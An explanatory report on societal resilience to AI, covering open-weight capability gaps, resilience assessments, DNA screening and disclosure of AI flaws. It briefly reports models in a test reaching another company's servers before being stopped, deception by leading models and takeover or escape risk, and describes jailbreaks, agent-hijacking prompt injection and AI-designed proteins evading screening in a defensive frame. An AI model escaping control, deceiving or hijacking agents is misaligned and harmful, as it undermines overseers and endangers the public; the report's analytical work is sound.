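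In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find the same race to the bottom in the history of steamboats, mines and meatpacking. They argue that regulation ended these races by making companies bear the cost of poor safety. Inspections and liability can do this, and labels can show buyers differences in safety that they could not otherwise see.

Their hopeful example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, did better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which took more risks, and they believe safety contributed to its success. But they also say that Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so the example depends on a regulator that could see what was going wrong and had the power to act. Someone buying a general-purpose AI model usually has no such regulator to rely on, and can't test the model for every use.

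### Slow change or one chance

The institutions that followed the Morris worm took up to 19 years to build. Whether there will be a similar amount of time to build institutions for AI depends partly on how fast AI spreads. In the slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. Before a new capability changes much, companies have to build products around it, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. They also try a system in minor jobs before trusting it with important ones, which gives people time to learn from its failures.

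This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on resilience. They think restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile. If thousands of products run on the same model, one flaw exposes all of them, much as worms once spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. A society that relied on the restriction would also be badly prepared if somebody leaked the model's weights.

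Slow adoption doesn't slow down criminals, however, because an attacker can do harm without the long process of reorganising a company, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2026. For misuse, their case rests on the separate claim that defenders can gain at least as much from AI as attackers. Their evidence is programs such as fuzzers, which feed software large numbers of odd inputs until it fails. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. Although anyone could download them, defenders still benefited because they had better access to their own systems.

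That is good evidence about software that somebody maintains, but weaker evidence about biology, where a defender who finds a weakness in the human body can't send everyone an update. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Governments can make those harder to get, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

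People can put prevention first without expecting a sudden leap in AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI could bring change slowly and still differ in kind from earlier technologies. It treats biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk. The main argument for putting prevention first is that a field can improve through its failures, as cybersecurity has, only if those failures leave people able to act on what they learn. The worm of 1988 destroyed no files, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading, and people might be unable to take power back from an AI system that had seized it.

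The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants safety designed into AI from the start. It argues that testing can find failures but cannot establish that important kinds of failure are absent, and that safety mechanisms get harder to add as more of society depends on AI. Its model is cryptography, where people kept breaking and patching early ciphers until researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions.

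Encryption is a large part of cybersecurity, so the precedent OpenAI chose also includes a success for prevention. That success will be hard to repeat because cryptographers could say exactly what an eavesdropper must not be able to learn, whereas nobody has an equally exact definition of a safe superintelligence. RESI thinks AI tools will speed up the research, but it had not yet settled on topics for its working groups.

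Narayanan and Kapoor respond to fears of AI takeover by calling catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk might be zero. They argue that a system that took orders absurdly literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it a major one. The Hugging Face break-in complicates this argument. The models misbehaved in a test and people stopped them, which fits the argument, but by then the models had reached another company's servers. A more deceptive system might also behave well in its minor jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have shown some deception, and consider it an engineering problem that better detection can address.

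The possibility that the risk is zero does not justify planning as though it is. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they recommend several policies that would help on either view, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The main conflict is over measures such as releasing open-weight models, which gives more defenders access to AI and reduces dependence on a few companies but could make a dangerous system impossible to control. OpenAI, which described both schools of thought in 2025, called resilience essential in either case.

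It makes sense to learn from failures when the harm is fraud or a crashed computer system, and to insist on prevention when the harm is an engineered pandemic. The choice depends less on how quickly AI spreads than on whether people can recover from the harm.

### The adaptation buffer

Delaying the spread of a capability is easier than preventing it forever. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) starts from the premise that any fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper to match over time. Work that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip within a couple of years. Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until the authorities have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land. Permanent limits on AI misuse would become similarly invasive, and would still fail.

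She proposes using the gap between the best models and the widely available ones, which she calls an adaptation buffer. During this limited time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

Restricting a model gives defenders only a short time to prepare. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Suppose a restricted model becomes able to break into hospital software on 1 January. With a four-month lag, attackers can download a model with the same ability by about 1 May, 17 weeks later. If evaluators take two weeks to recognise the capability, and software makers take four weeks to find the flaws and six to write and test the fixes, hospitals have five weeks to install them. The lengths of these stages are invented, but any delay in an early stage leaves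 hospitals less time.

Several groups, including AISI and Lyptus Research, have measured the gap for hacking in particular. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes the Lyptus study, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page gives a later estimate.

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
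| AISI | Short hacking tasks, with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | A long attack on a simulated company network, with GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Offensive hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Lyptus also found that the length of the hacking tasks AI can manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Models that anyone can download trail the best closed models by that same 5.7 months, so they handle tasks about half as long.

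These numbers are all approximate. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. If that applied to Epoch AI's average, the gap would be nearly eight months instead of four. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimates what open-weight models can do, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

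The gap can also close quickly for a particular skill. In the summer of 2026, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep told SC Media (*More Mythos-like models are coming*) that no open-weight model came close to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, at producing working attacks. In November, the testing company Vals published results from simulated break-ins (Mediafax, *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*). A DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73% of the objectives, against about 81% for a restricted OpenAI model. In the harder scenario, the DeepSeek model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and the OpenAI model achieved 27. But an attempt with the DeepSeek model cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model.

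Some defenders have used their head start well. After getting early access to Mythos, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

The evidence from other companies is harder to interpret. Anthropic gave several large firms early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares the change in the number of flaws disclosed by 13 of them with the change at 267 Chinese firms, which could not join. A summary carried by Mediafax puts the effect at about 120% more flaws disclosed. The estimate falls to about 40% when the comparison group is 26 large firms from outside China. The comparison works only if disclosures would have grown at the same rate in both groups without the programme,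 and Anthropic chose the participants, so the smaller estimate may be safer. A disclosed flaw may also remain unfixed on some customers' computers.

Getting fixes to users may be the weakest part of the process. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update. But the repaired code can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks after the fixes became public but before users received them. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Withholding the bug's details does not protect users in that position. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open release who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't.

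Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. First, developers can delay open release. The Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A two-week delay would add about an eighth to a 17-week buffer. Second, researchers can forecast a dangerous capability before it arrives, and two months' warning would lengthen the same buffer by about half.

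Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Very fast progress could bring several new threats at once, and a new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the danger may start with the most advanced closed model, leaving society no time to prepare.

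### What other fields can add

Public health agencies look for harm that victims have not recognised. Doctors report certain diseases to them, so officials can spot an outbreak before most patients know what they have. AI-assisted fraud and slow social effects call for similar monitoring, because a system that relies on complaints will miss much of the damage.

Fire safety rules protect buyers who can't judge quality themselves. A tenant doesn't have to inspect the wiring, because the builder has to follow a building code. OpenAI cites building codes when it proposes that developers agree on shared safety standards. But building codes work largely because an inspector can refuse to approve a building, and a voluntary agreement among developers gives nobody that power.

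Aviation combines learning from failure with prevention. Independent boards investigate crashes, and regulators can penalise airlines and manufacturers that fall short. According to RESI, early aviation relied on flying planes and fixing what failed until engineers understood problems such as turbulence well enough to design for them. This approach was tolerable because no single crash threatened everyone.

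Nuclear power comes closest to what prevention-first advocates want. An operator has to satisfy a regulator before starting a reactor, and in some countries operators also insure one another, so each has a stake in the others' safety. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced to cut corners on nuclear power, because an accident hurts the country that allows it. Controls on the weapons have a physical basis, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get, whereas AI has no equivalent material for inspectors to count.

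## Finding exposed institutions and strengthening them

A government cannot strengthen every hospital, bank and waterworks at once, so it first has to find out which are least prepared. It cannot learn this by testing AI models, because the same model can do far more damage in one place than in another. For example, a model that helps amateurs break into computers is much more dangerous to utilities with no technical staff than to utilities that install every software update.

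### Measuring how prepared a country is

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to assess the society that an AI model enters as well as the model. It adapts methods that researchers and governments use for other shocks, such as natural disasters. An assessor chooses a country and a risk, then collects indicators, which are measurable stand-ins for things that can't be measured directly. For example, nobody can observe in advance how a health service would handle a chemical attack, but an assessor can count trained doctors and stockpiled medicines.

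The indicators fall into three groups:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to hurt, such as poverty or heavy reliance on online services.
- Coping capacity covers whatever helps in the immediate aftermath, such as emergency services and people who can repair hacked systems.
- Adaptive capacity covers policies that reduce the risk over years, such as training more security specialists.

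Research on disasters often adds transformative capacity, the ability to change a system fundamentally instead of restoring it. A hospital that reinstalls its old software after an attack has coped, but it remains vulnerable to the same attack. Gandhi and colleagues count transformation as part of adaptive capacity. Their examples include government agencies using AI to find and repair vulnerabilities on a large scale.

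How to score all this is still open. An assessor could send questionnaires to local officials, ask outside experts, use published statistics or combine the three, and could report the result as a number or as a label such as "high readiness". Gandhi and colleagues propose no weights, so an assessor has no rule for deciding whether a large stockpile of medicines makes up for a shortage of hospital beds.

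They tried the framework on Australia, using public data on its readiness for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological attacks. They did not attempt an overall score. These are some of the figures they collected:

| Group | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 (average for the OECD group of mostly rich countries: 4.6) |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more employees that suffered cyberattacks | 30.5% (OECD average: 19.5%) |
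| Coping | Real-time disease surveillance and reporting | 100%, first in the world |
| Coping | Cybersecurity professionals, estimated from software developers on GitHub | 1.8 million developers, 19th in the world |
| Adaptive | Oversight of research that could be misused | 50%, second in the world |
| Adaptive | Global Cybersecurity Index | Top tier |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices | 15% |

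The last two rows show that a country can score well on an indicator by having plans on paper. The index rates Australia as an international role model for cybersecurity, yet about six in seven of its government bodies did not meet the country's own requirements, a problem that an assessor using only the index would have missed.

Rankings are also difficult to interpret. Australia came second in the world for research oversight with a score of 50%, even though it did not require companies to screen DNA orders. Second place may only mean that most countries do worse. Gandhi and colleagues call this their main practical problem, because they had neither a definition of adequate resilience nor comparable figures for other countries.

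Some of the stand-in measures are also weak. Most people who write software on GitHub are not security specialists. Australia scored 100% for its epidemiology workforce because the test required only one field epidemiologist per 200,000 people. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had trained for a chemical or biological attack in the past year. Six hospitals are too few to represent the country, but the survey did measure whether hospitals had trained.

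The trial was still useful because it identified gaps in medical stockpiles, checks on purchases of dangerous materials and cybersecurity practice across government, as well as a shortage of skilled staff. A minister could act on any of these without an overall score.

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that developers use such assessments to decide how strict a model's safeguards should be in each country. This would work better against accidents than against attacks. Attackers can live outside the country they attack, so restricting a model in a badly defended country does little to protect that country from them.

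### Rating what companies contribute

Australia's exposure also depends on foreign companies' choices. In July 2024, a faulty update from the American security firm CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, costing more than A$1 billion. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts the framework to companies that deploy AI agents, including those that don't train their own models.

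Four of the 16 indicators measure vulnerability, four measure coping and eight measure adaptive capacity. Most came from a list of priority measures by the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. The vulnerability indicators include how much an AI agent may do without approval and whether the company presents agents as if they were employees. The coping indicators include the means to halt an agent quickly and to repair the harm it has done. Those for adaptive capacity include publishing incidents and paying outsiders to find flaws.

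Simons and colleagues applied the indicators to Microsoft, which publishes a lot about how it governs AI. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the passages they found and kept 142 that matched an indicator. Then they judged whether each passage was a firm commitment or an aspiration, and whether Microsoft kept the responsibility or passed it to customers.

Microsoft's documents were strongest where safety also helps sell the product. They gave a lot of space to tying each agent to a verified identity with limited permissions, testing what agents can do, and selling security tools. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as capabilities it would refuse to deploy, emergency shutdown, redress for people harmed by an agent, and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues also thought Microsoft was increasing society's exposure by encouraging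 customers to move from AI assistants to largely autonomous "digital workers".

Counting keywords alone would have made Microsoft look strong in two areas where it is weak. Risk thresholds produced the most matches, 25, but the company's policy requires further review of models in its most dangerous category and does not forbid their deployment. Error remediation produced 15, but the documents mostly used "remediation" to mean fixing security problems, not compensating anyone.

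The study demonstrates the method and does not give Microsoft a score. It relies on public documents, which may omit measures the company has taken and describe others it never put into practice. Nobody has yet checked whether a second reader would sort the passages the same way, or whether companies that do well on the indicators have fewer incidents.

Simons and colleagues also warn that talk of resilience can shift responsibility onto the people who have to live with a company's decisions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, similarly argues that preparing society should reinforce AI governance rather than replace it.

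### From assessment to action

Someone then has to do something about the gaps. Bernardi and colleagues, whose scheme of avoiding, defending against and remedying harm helps people to think up measures, also describe a cycle for putting them into practice. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep repeating this cycle:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
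3. Implement the best ones and measure whether they work.

The first step is to gather information at every stage of a model's life. When an unusually large training run is registered, it can be a clue to where new capabilities will appear. Evaluations reveal some of these capabilities before release, and usage data later show where organisations rely on the model. Incident reports show what has gone wrong, although it is often hard to trace a harm to AI.

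Researchers can compare responses by their cost, their effectiveness and how they affect harmless uses of AI. They can model the effects or run controlled trials. Sometimes the right response doesn't exist yet and somebody has to invent it, as with airbags in early cars.

Progress often stalls at the third step. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why known remedies go unused. The people who need to act may not have heard of the remedies, the responsible institutions may lack money, skills or authority, and some measures need several countries to act together. A better risk assessment would help only with the first.

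Very few AI defences have completed the cycle. Bengio and colleagues find current efforts uneven and largely untested, and point out that it is hard to design measures while researchers know so little about which harms are most likely. Results from one place also may not hold elsewhere, because language, income and local institutions affect them. For example, a media literacy course that helps teenagers in one country may do nothing for pensioners in another.

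### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from a digital sequence requires physical DNA, and the easiest way to get it is usually to order it from a company. A company that screens orders compares each one with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer looks suspicious. It then fills, delays or refuses the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains. Governments decide whether companies are required to screen.

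The United States has repeatedly changed its policy on nucleic acid screening. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to mandatory screening for federally funded research. The White House issued its screening framework in April 2024, according to *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. President Trump rescinded the order behind the framework in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it. In June 2026, more than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether a new framework existed.

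A new policy eventually arrived, and biosecurity experts gave it "tempered praise", according to a summary of a Science article in Homeland Security News Wire. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, calls the system workable but points out that it covers only federally funded science, not purchases made with private money.

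Congress could close that gap. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* describes a bill from January 2026 under which the Commerce Department would make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June supporting mandatory screening. ChinaTalk notes that screening would place little burden on their companies, since most of it falls on DNA suppliers.

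A legal duty to screen would not ensure that companies screen well. The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves, which left dangerous gaps, according to *Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) by the advocacy group ARI. ARI wants outsiders to audit suppliers and send them test orders involving suspicious sequences and customers.

Screening is one of the few defences that researchers have tested against AI. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes an October 2025 study in Science, which found that some proteins redesigned with AI could get past the screening software in computer tests. The researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software makers shipped fixes before the study appeared. The fixes are encouraging, but the finding means that a supplier who passed a test in 2024 could have failed the same kind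 of test a year later. Somebody has to pay for the updates and check that suppliers install them.

DNA screening software that looks for resemblance to known threats will always struggle with new designs. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported that a US government standard would require DNA suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, starting on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that deadline, the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. An assessment could therefore give a country credit for the standard even though its suppliers did not yet know how to meet it.

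Screening in one country is also not enough, since a determined buyer needs only one careless supplier. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. That figure counts companies, not orders, so it doesn't show how much DNA is shipped unscreened. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to the American market. This would put pressure on foreign suppliers that want American customers, but not on other suppliers.

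Because screening can fail, the OpenAI Foundation's programme under Zaremba favours measures that work against any pathogen. Cleaner indoor air and good protective masks could slow an airborne disease that nobody has seen before, whereas a vaccine stockpile helps only against diseases that somebody anticipated. Owners of schools and offices would have to improve their ventilation, while health agencies would have to buy the masks and watch for unusual outbreaks. Zaremba's essay sets out the programme's aims and has no results to report yet.

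### Fraud, fabricated media and young users

Responsibility for countering fake media is spread across many people and institutions. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could ask new users to prove they are human, which would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts. Whoever takes or edits a photograph can attach a record of where it came from. Platforms can label fakes or let users add corrections. In an extreme case, a government can rerun an election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for reasons unrelated to AI.

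Casper and Mindermann include teaching the public to recognise AI scams and fake content among their goals for resilience. This could backfire. If people learn that any recording might be fake, a politician caught on a genuine one can call it a fabrication. Bernardi and colleagues discuss this problem, known as the liar's dividend. Records of origin deal with it better than general warnings, because they help honest people prove that something is real. They are less useful against scammers, who will send videos without such records, because many genuine videos lack them too.

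At least one defence against fraud has measured results. The FBI team froze more than half of the money at stake in the cases it handled in 2025. The freezes depended on victims and banks reacting quickly, and victims didn't need to know whether AI had written the message. Banks and police can improve this defence without waiting for software that reliably detects fakes.

There is even less evidence on children and teenagers. Zaremba hopes that research on their learning, relationships and development will lead to design principles for AI products and help schools and families decide when to use those products. Developers would have to follow the principles, and schools would choose which products to allow.

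Some evidence suggests that design matters: Bengio and colleagues cite a 2025 study of high-school mathematics, by Hamsa Bastani and others, which found that generative AI without guardrails can harm learning. But a finding about mathematics homework doesn't settle what a chatbot should say to a lonely 14-year-old. Schools are making these decisions now, so for now it makes sense to prefer rules they can easily change.

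### Utilities, hospitals and local government

Large companies can buy good cybersecurity, and they were also the first to get early access to the most capable models. Zaremba expects that the poorer organisations his programme is meant to help will have much more trouble setting up AI-based defences quickly enough.

One way to help is to fix widely used software. Bengio and colleagues describe TRACTOR, a DARPA project to translate old programs from C into Rust, a language that prevents a common type of memory error. DARPA also ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to develop AI systems that secure the software behind critical infrastructure. Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA's investment in the competition as an example of preparing for a capability before it spreads. A town council can benefit from such work without hiring programmers, but only if someone installs the repaired software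 on its computers.

The other way is to send people to small organisations to do the repairs. A tool that finds 50 weaknesses in a hospital's network helps little if the only technician has time to fix five. It may even make matters worse, because attackers can use similar tools to find the other 45. Small organisations also need backup power and spare equipment in case an attack succeeds.

Data on how well prepared these organisations are can be quite subjective. To illustrate readiness, Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 409 people from 57 countries gave their views on preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Respondents' confidence is worth knowing, but it doesn't show whether services such as water supply would keep running during an attack.

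### A worked example: a small water utility

A hypothetical utility supplies 12,000 people on an annual budget of $3 million. It has six operators and an IT contractor who visits once a month. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The threat is a criminal who wants a ransom. The utility's staff control the pumps through remote-access software, and the software's maker has just published a fix for a serious vulnerability. The criminal spends three days using AI to work out from the fix how to attack computers that don't have it yet, then gets in and stops the pumps.

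The utility already has some defences. Its staff use passwords, the contractor installs fixes on each visit, and under the written emergency plan, the operators run the pumps by hand. A questionnaire would probably record all three without examining them further.

A proper check reveals two gaps. If a fix comes out the day after the contractor's visit, it waits about 29 days to be installed, and for 26 of those days the criminal has a working attack. The operators have also never tried the emergency plan. When the assessor has them try it, they take nine hours to get every pump running by hand, because the two people who knew the old controls have retired. The storage tanks hold only six hours of water, so the town would have no water for three hours.

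The assessor recommends four measures, each with an owner:

| Measure | Owner | Cost (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Second proof of identity for remote logins | Utility manager | $5,000 once |
| Separate the pump controls from the office network | Utility manager, with the equipment supplier | $40,000 once |
| An engineer, shared by 20 utilities, who installs fixes within two days | State water agency | $10,000 a year |
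| Practise running the pumps by hand twice a year | Chief operator | $4,800 a year |

The first year costs $59,800, which is about 2% of the budget or $5 per resident. Each later year costs $14,800, or about $1.23 per resident. Sharing the engineer makes the biggest difference, because she and her tools cost $200,000 a year, almost 7% of the budget if the utility hired her on its own.

The plan has weak points too. The engineer has to reach ten utilities a day to meet her deadline, which she can do only if the fixes don't require visits. A second login check won't help if the vulnerability lets the criminal skip the login altogether. In that case the town depends on how quickly the operators can get the pumps running by hand, so that time should be tracked. If two practice sessions cut it to five hours, the operators have an hour to spare, but they could lose that margin if somebody else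 retires or the town grows.

The manager also has to track how quickly criminals can attack. A two-day repair service is fast enough while attackers need three days. If a new AI model lets them attack in one, the utility is exposed again, even though nothing at the waterworks has changed.

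## Disclosing flaws and sharing warnings

Before a small water utility can install a fix, somebody has to find the flaw, tell the software's maker and get the news to the utility. Cybersecurity has an established process for this called coordinated disclosure. AI developers have borrowed parts of it, but it works better for flaws in ordinary software than for flaws in AI models.

### From finder to fix

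Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that anyone can log in to the utility's remote-access software without a password. She reports this privately to the company that makes the software. Its staff triage the report, which means they check whether the flaw is real, judge how serious it is and decide how soon to deal with it.

The flaw also gets a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software flaws that the American nonprofit MITRE has run since 1999. The shared number lets a software maker, a government agency and a hospital technician know they are discussing the same flaw. Many software companies can assign numbers to flaws in their own products. The list depends on US government funding, which nearly ran out in 2025.

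When the researcher reports the flaw, she sets a date for publishing it. She gives the company 90 days, a common allowance, which end on 30 May. Publishing at once would let criminals use the flaw before anyone had a fix, but without a deadline the company could put off the repair indefinitely while its customers remained exposed. The company releases and announces a patch on 20 May. The utility learns from the announcement that it has a patch to install, but criminals also learn about the flaw.

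If 50 companies use the faulty code, CERT/CC can contact all of them so that the researcher doesn't have to. Its online platform, VINCE, lets finders and affected companies work on the same case.

### Paying and protecting the finders

Companies that want such reports have to make it safe to send them, because probing someone else's system can be a crime. A disclosure policy tells researchers what they may test. Some policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A bug bounty also pays researchers for the flaws they report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, cite earlier research showing that bounties bring in more reports, often for less than companies spend on finding flaws in-house.

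Google paid over $17 million for reports of security flaws in 2025, a record, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023 and had paid rewards for 409 flaws by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI had raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000. But the average payment over three months was only $590.95, according to DIGIT, so people who find flaws can usually expect far less than the top reward.

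Most companies that sell AI are less welcoming. Piao and colleagues examined 264 of them, including app makers and model developers. Of these companies, 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific flaws in their policies. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 67% had a safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. Without such a clause, a researcher who tests a company's AI does not know whether the company will sue her.

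### Why AI flaws fit the routine badly

The maker of the remote-access software can fix the login flaw by changing some code. When OpenAI opened its first bounty, it excluded problems with the models themselves because they are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Other companies have since accepted some of these problems. Piao and colleagues counted how often policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope:

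| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or stealing its details) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that the AI reads) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 1 | 6 |

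The counts are small because few policies mention AI at all, but companies tend to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property, such as model extraction, more readily than reports about what their models say. Yet Piao and colleagues found that most public AI incidents concern harmful content.

Google's reasons for this are that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The first reason is good enough if the user has persuaded a chatbot to swear, but much weaker if the user wants help making a weapon, because the victims will be other people.

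Attacks that exploit AI flaws also don't work every time. When OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March, it asked researchers who report a way of hijacking an AI agent to show that it works at least half the time. A malicious email that hijacks one agent in 20 would fail this test, yet an attacker who sent it to 10,000 agents would hijack about 500. A threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it would make more sense to lower it when the possible harm is large.

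OpenAI may already allow for this. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, quotes programme rules that accept unreliable attacks if the researcher can show that the impact is high and the result was not a fluke. The essay still calls the 50% rule far too strict.

So far, the safety bounty has paid for very few flaws. DIGIT counted two rewards in the first few days, averaging $500. The essay later counted six, with a recent average of $250, the programme's minimum. According to the essay, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders can't tell whether this is right.

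Google's AI bounty attracted more reports, although it is broader and had been running longer. In its first year it received over 140 reports and paid more than $50,000, according to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one report in six led to a product change, a rate similar to that of Google's other bounties. This suggests that outsiders can find AI flaws worth fixing, at least when the company accepts reports about the right kinds. Larger rewards may also help. At a single AI event in Tokyo in 2025, Google received over 70 reports and paid more than $400,000, according to a post by Security Cyber.

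Publication is the hardest step in disclosing AI flaws. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of requests it should refuse. The developer may block one version while a variation still works. If the technique also works on open-weight models, people who have downloaded those models can keep using it whatever the developer does. In such cases, there may be no safe date to publish the details.

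Developers therefore look for universal jailbreaks in private. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology to $50,000. Researchers have to apply, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic runs a similar programme paying up to $35,000, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no reward of this kind at DeepSeek.

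Keeping the technique secret is sensible, but it weakens the position of the person who found the flaw. Ordinarily she can publish if the company does nothing, but a non-disclosure agreement may remove that threat. A developer could instead agree to publish, by a fixed date, how serious the flaw was and whether an outsider had checked the fix, without revealing how the technique works.

### One report for many developers

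An attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. Developers rarely pass reports on to their competitors, so whoever finds the attack has to report it to each developer separately. Otherwise, users of the other models may remain exposed.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his co-authors called for standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a relay that would send a single report to everyone whose product the flaw affects. Their follow-up, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), compares 12 existing reporting systems and draws on consultations with 49 experts from 32 organisations.

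The 12 systems differ in almost every way. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three allow anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know some of the systems existed. Reporters wanted short forms, while recipients wanted details such as the model's version and whether the finder had reached it through a website or another product. Only two forms include a question about whether the finder has already made the flaw public. Recipients need to know this to decide what to fix first.

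Longpre and colleagues built a single form to replace this duplication. It starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material as evidence can be illegal, so the form directs those cases to the proper authorities instead of accepting them. For all other flaws, the reporter fills in six required fields and any optional ones she chooses.

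The form produces a report that computers can read. The reporter can download it or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. By default the system keeps no copy, so there is no central collection of unfixed flaws to steal.

FLARE-AI was an early demonstration when Longpre and colleagues described it, although several organisations had committed to connecting to it. Security researchers tried prototypes using flaws they had already found, but there are no figures yet on whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. Delivering reports is only part of what CERT/CC does for software. If one developer needs 30 days to respond to a shared flaw and another needs 90, someone has to stop the first from publishing early. FLARE-AI leaves that task to the finder and whichever coordinator she includes.

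### Why companies hold back warnings

Disclosure tells the people who can fix a flaw about it. Other organisations also need to know how criminals are attacking, and information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) exist to tell them. In 1998 President Clinton issued a directive encouraging American industries that run critical infrastructure to set up such centres. Banks and hospitals have separate centres, and many centres charge dues.

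Suppose criminals email an infected attachment to a bank's staff. The bank gives its information-sharing centre a copy of the attachment and the address of the computer that sent it. The centre removes the bank's name and warns its other members, who can block the attachment and the address before the criminals reach them. Members also exchange advice on which defences worked.

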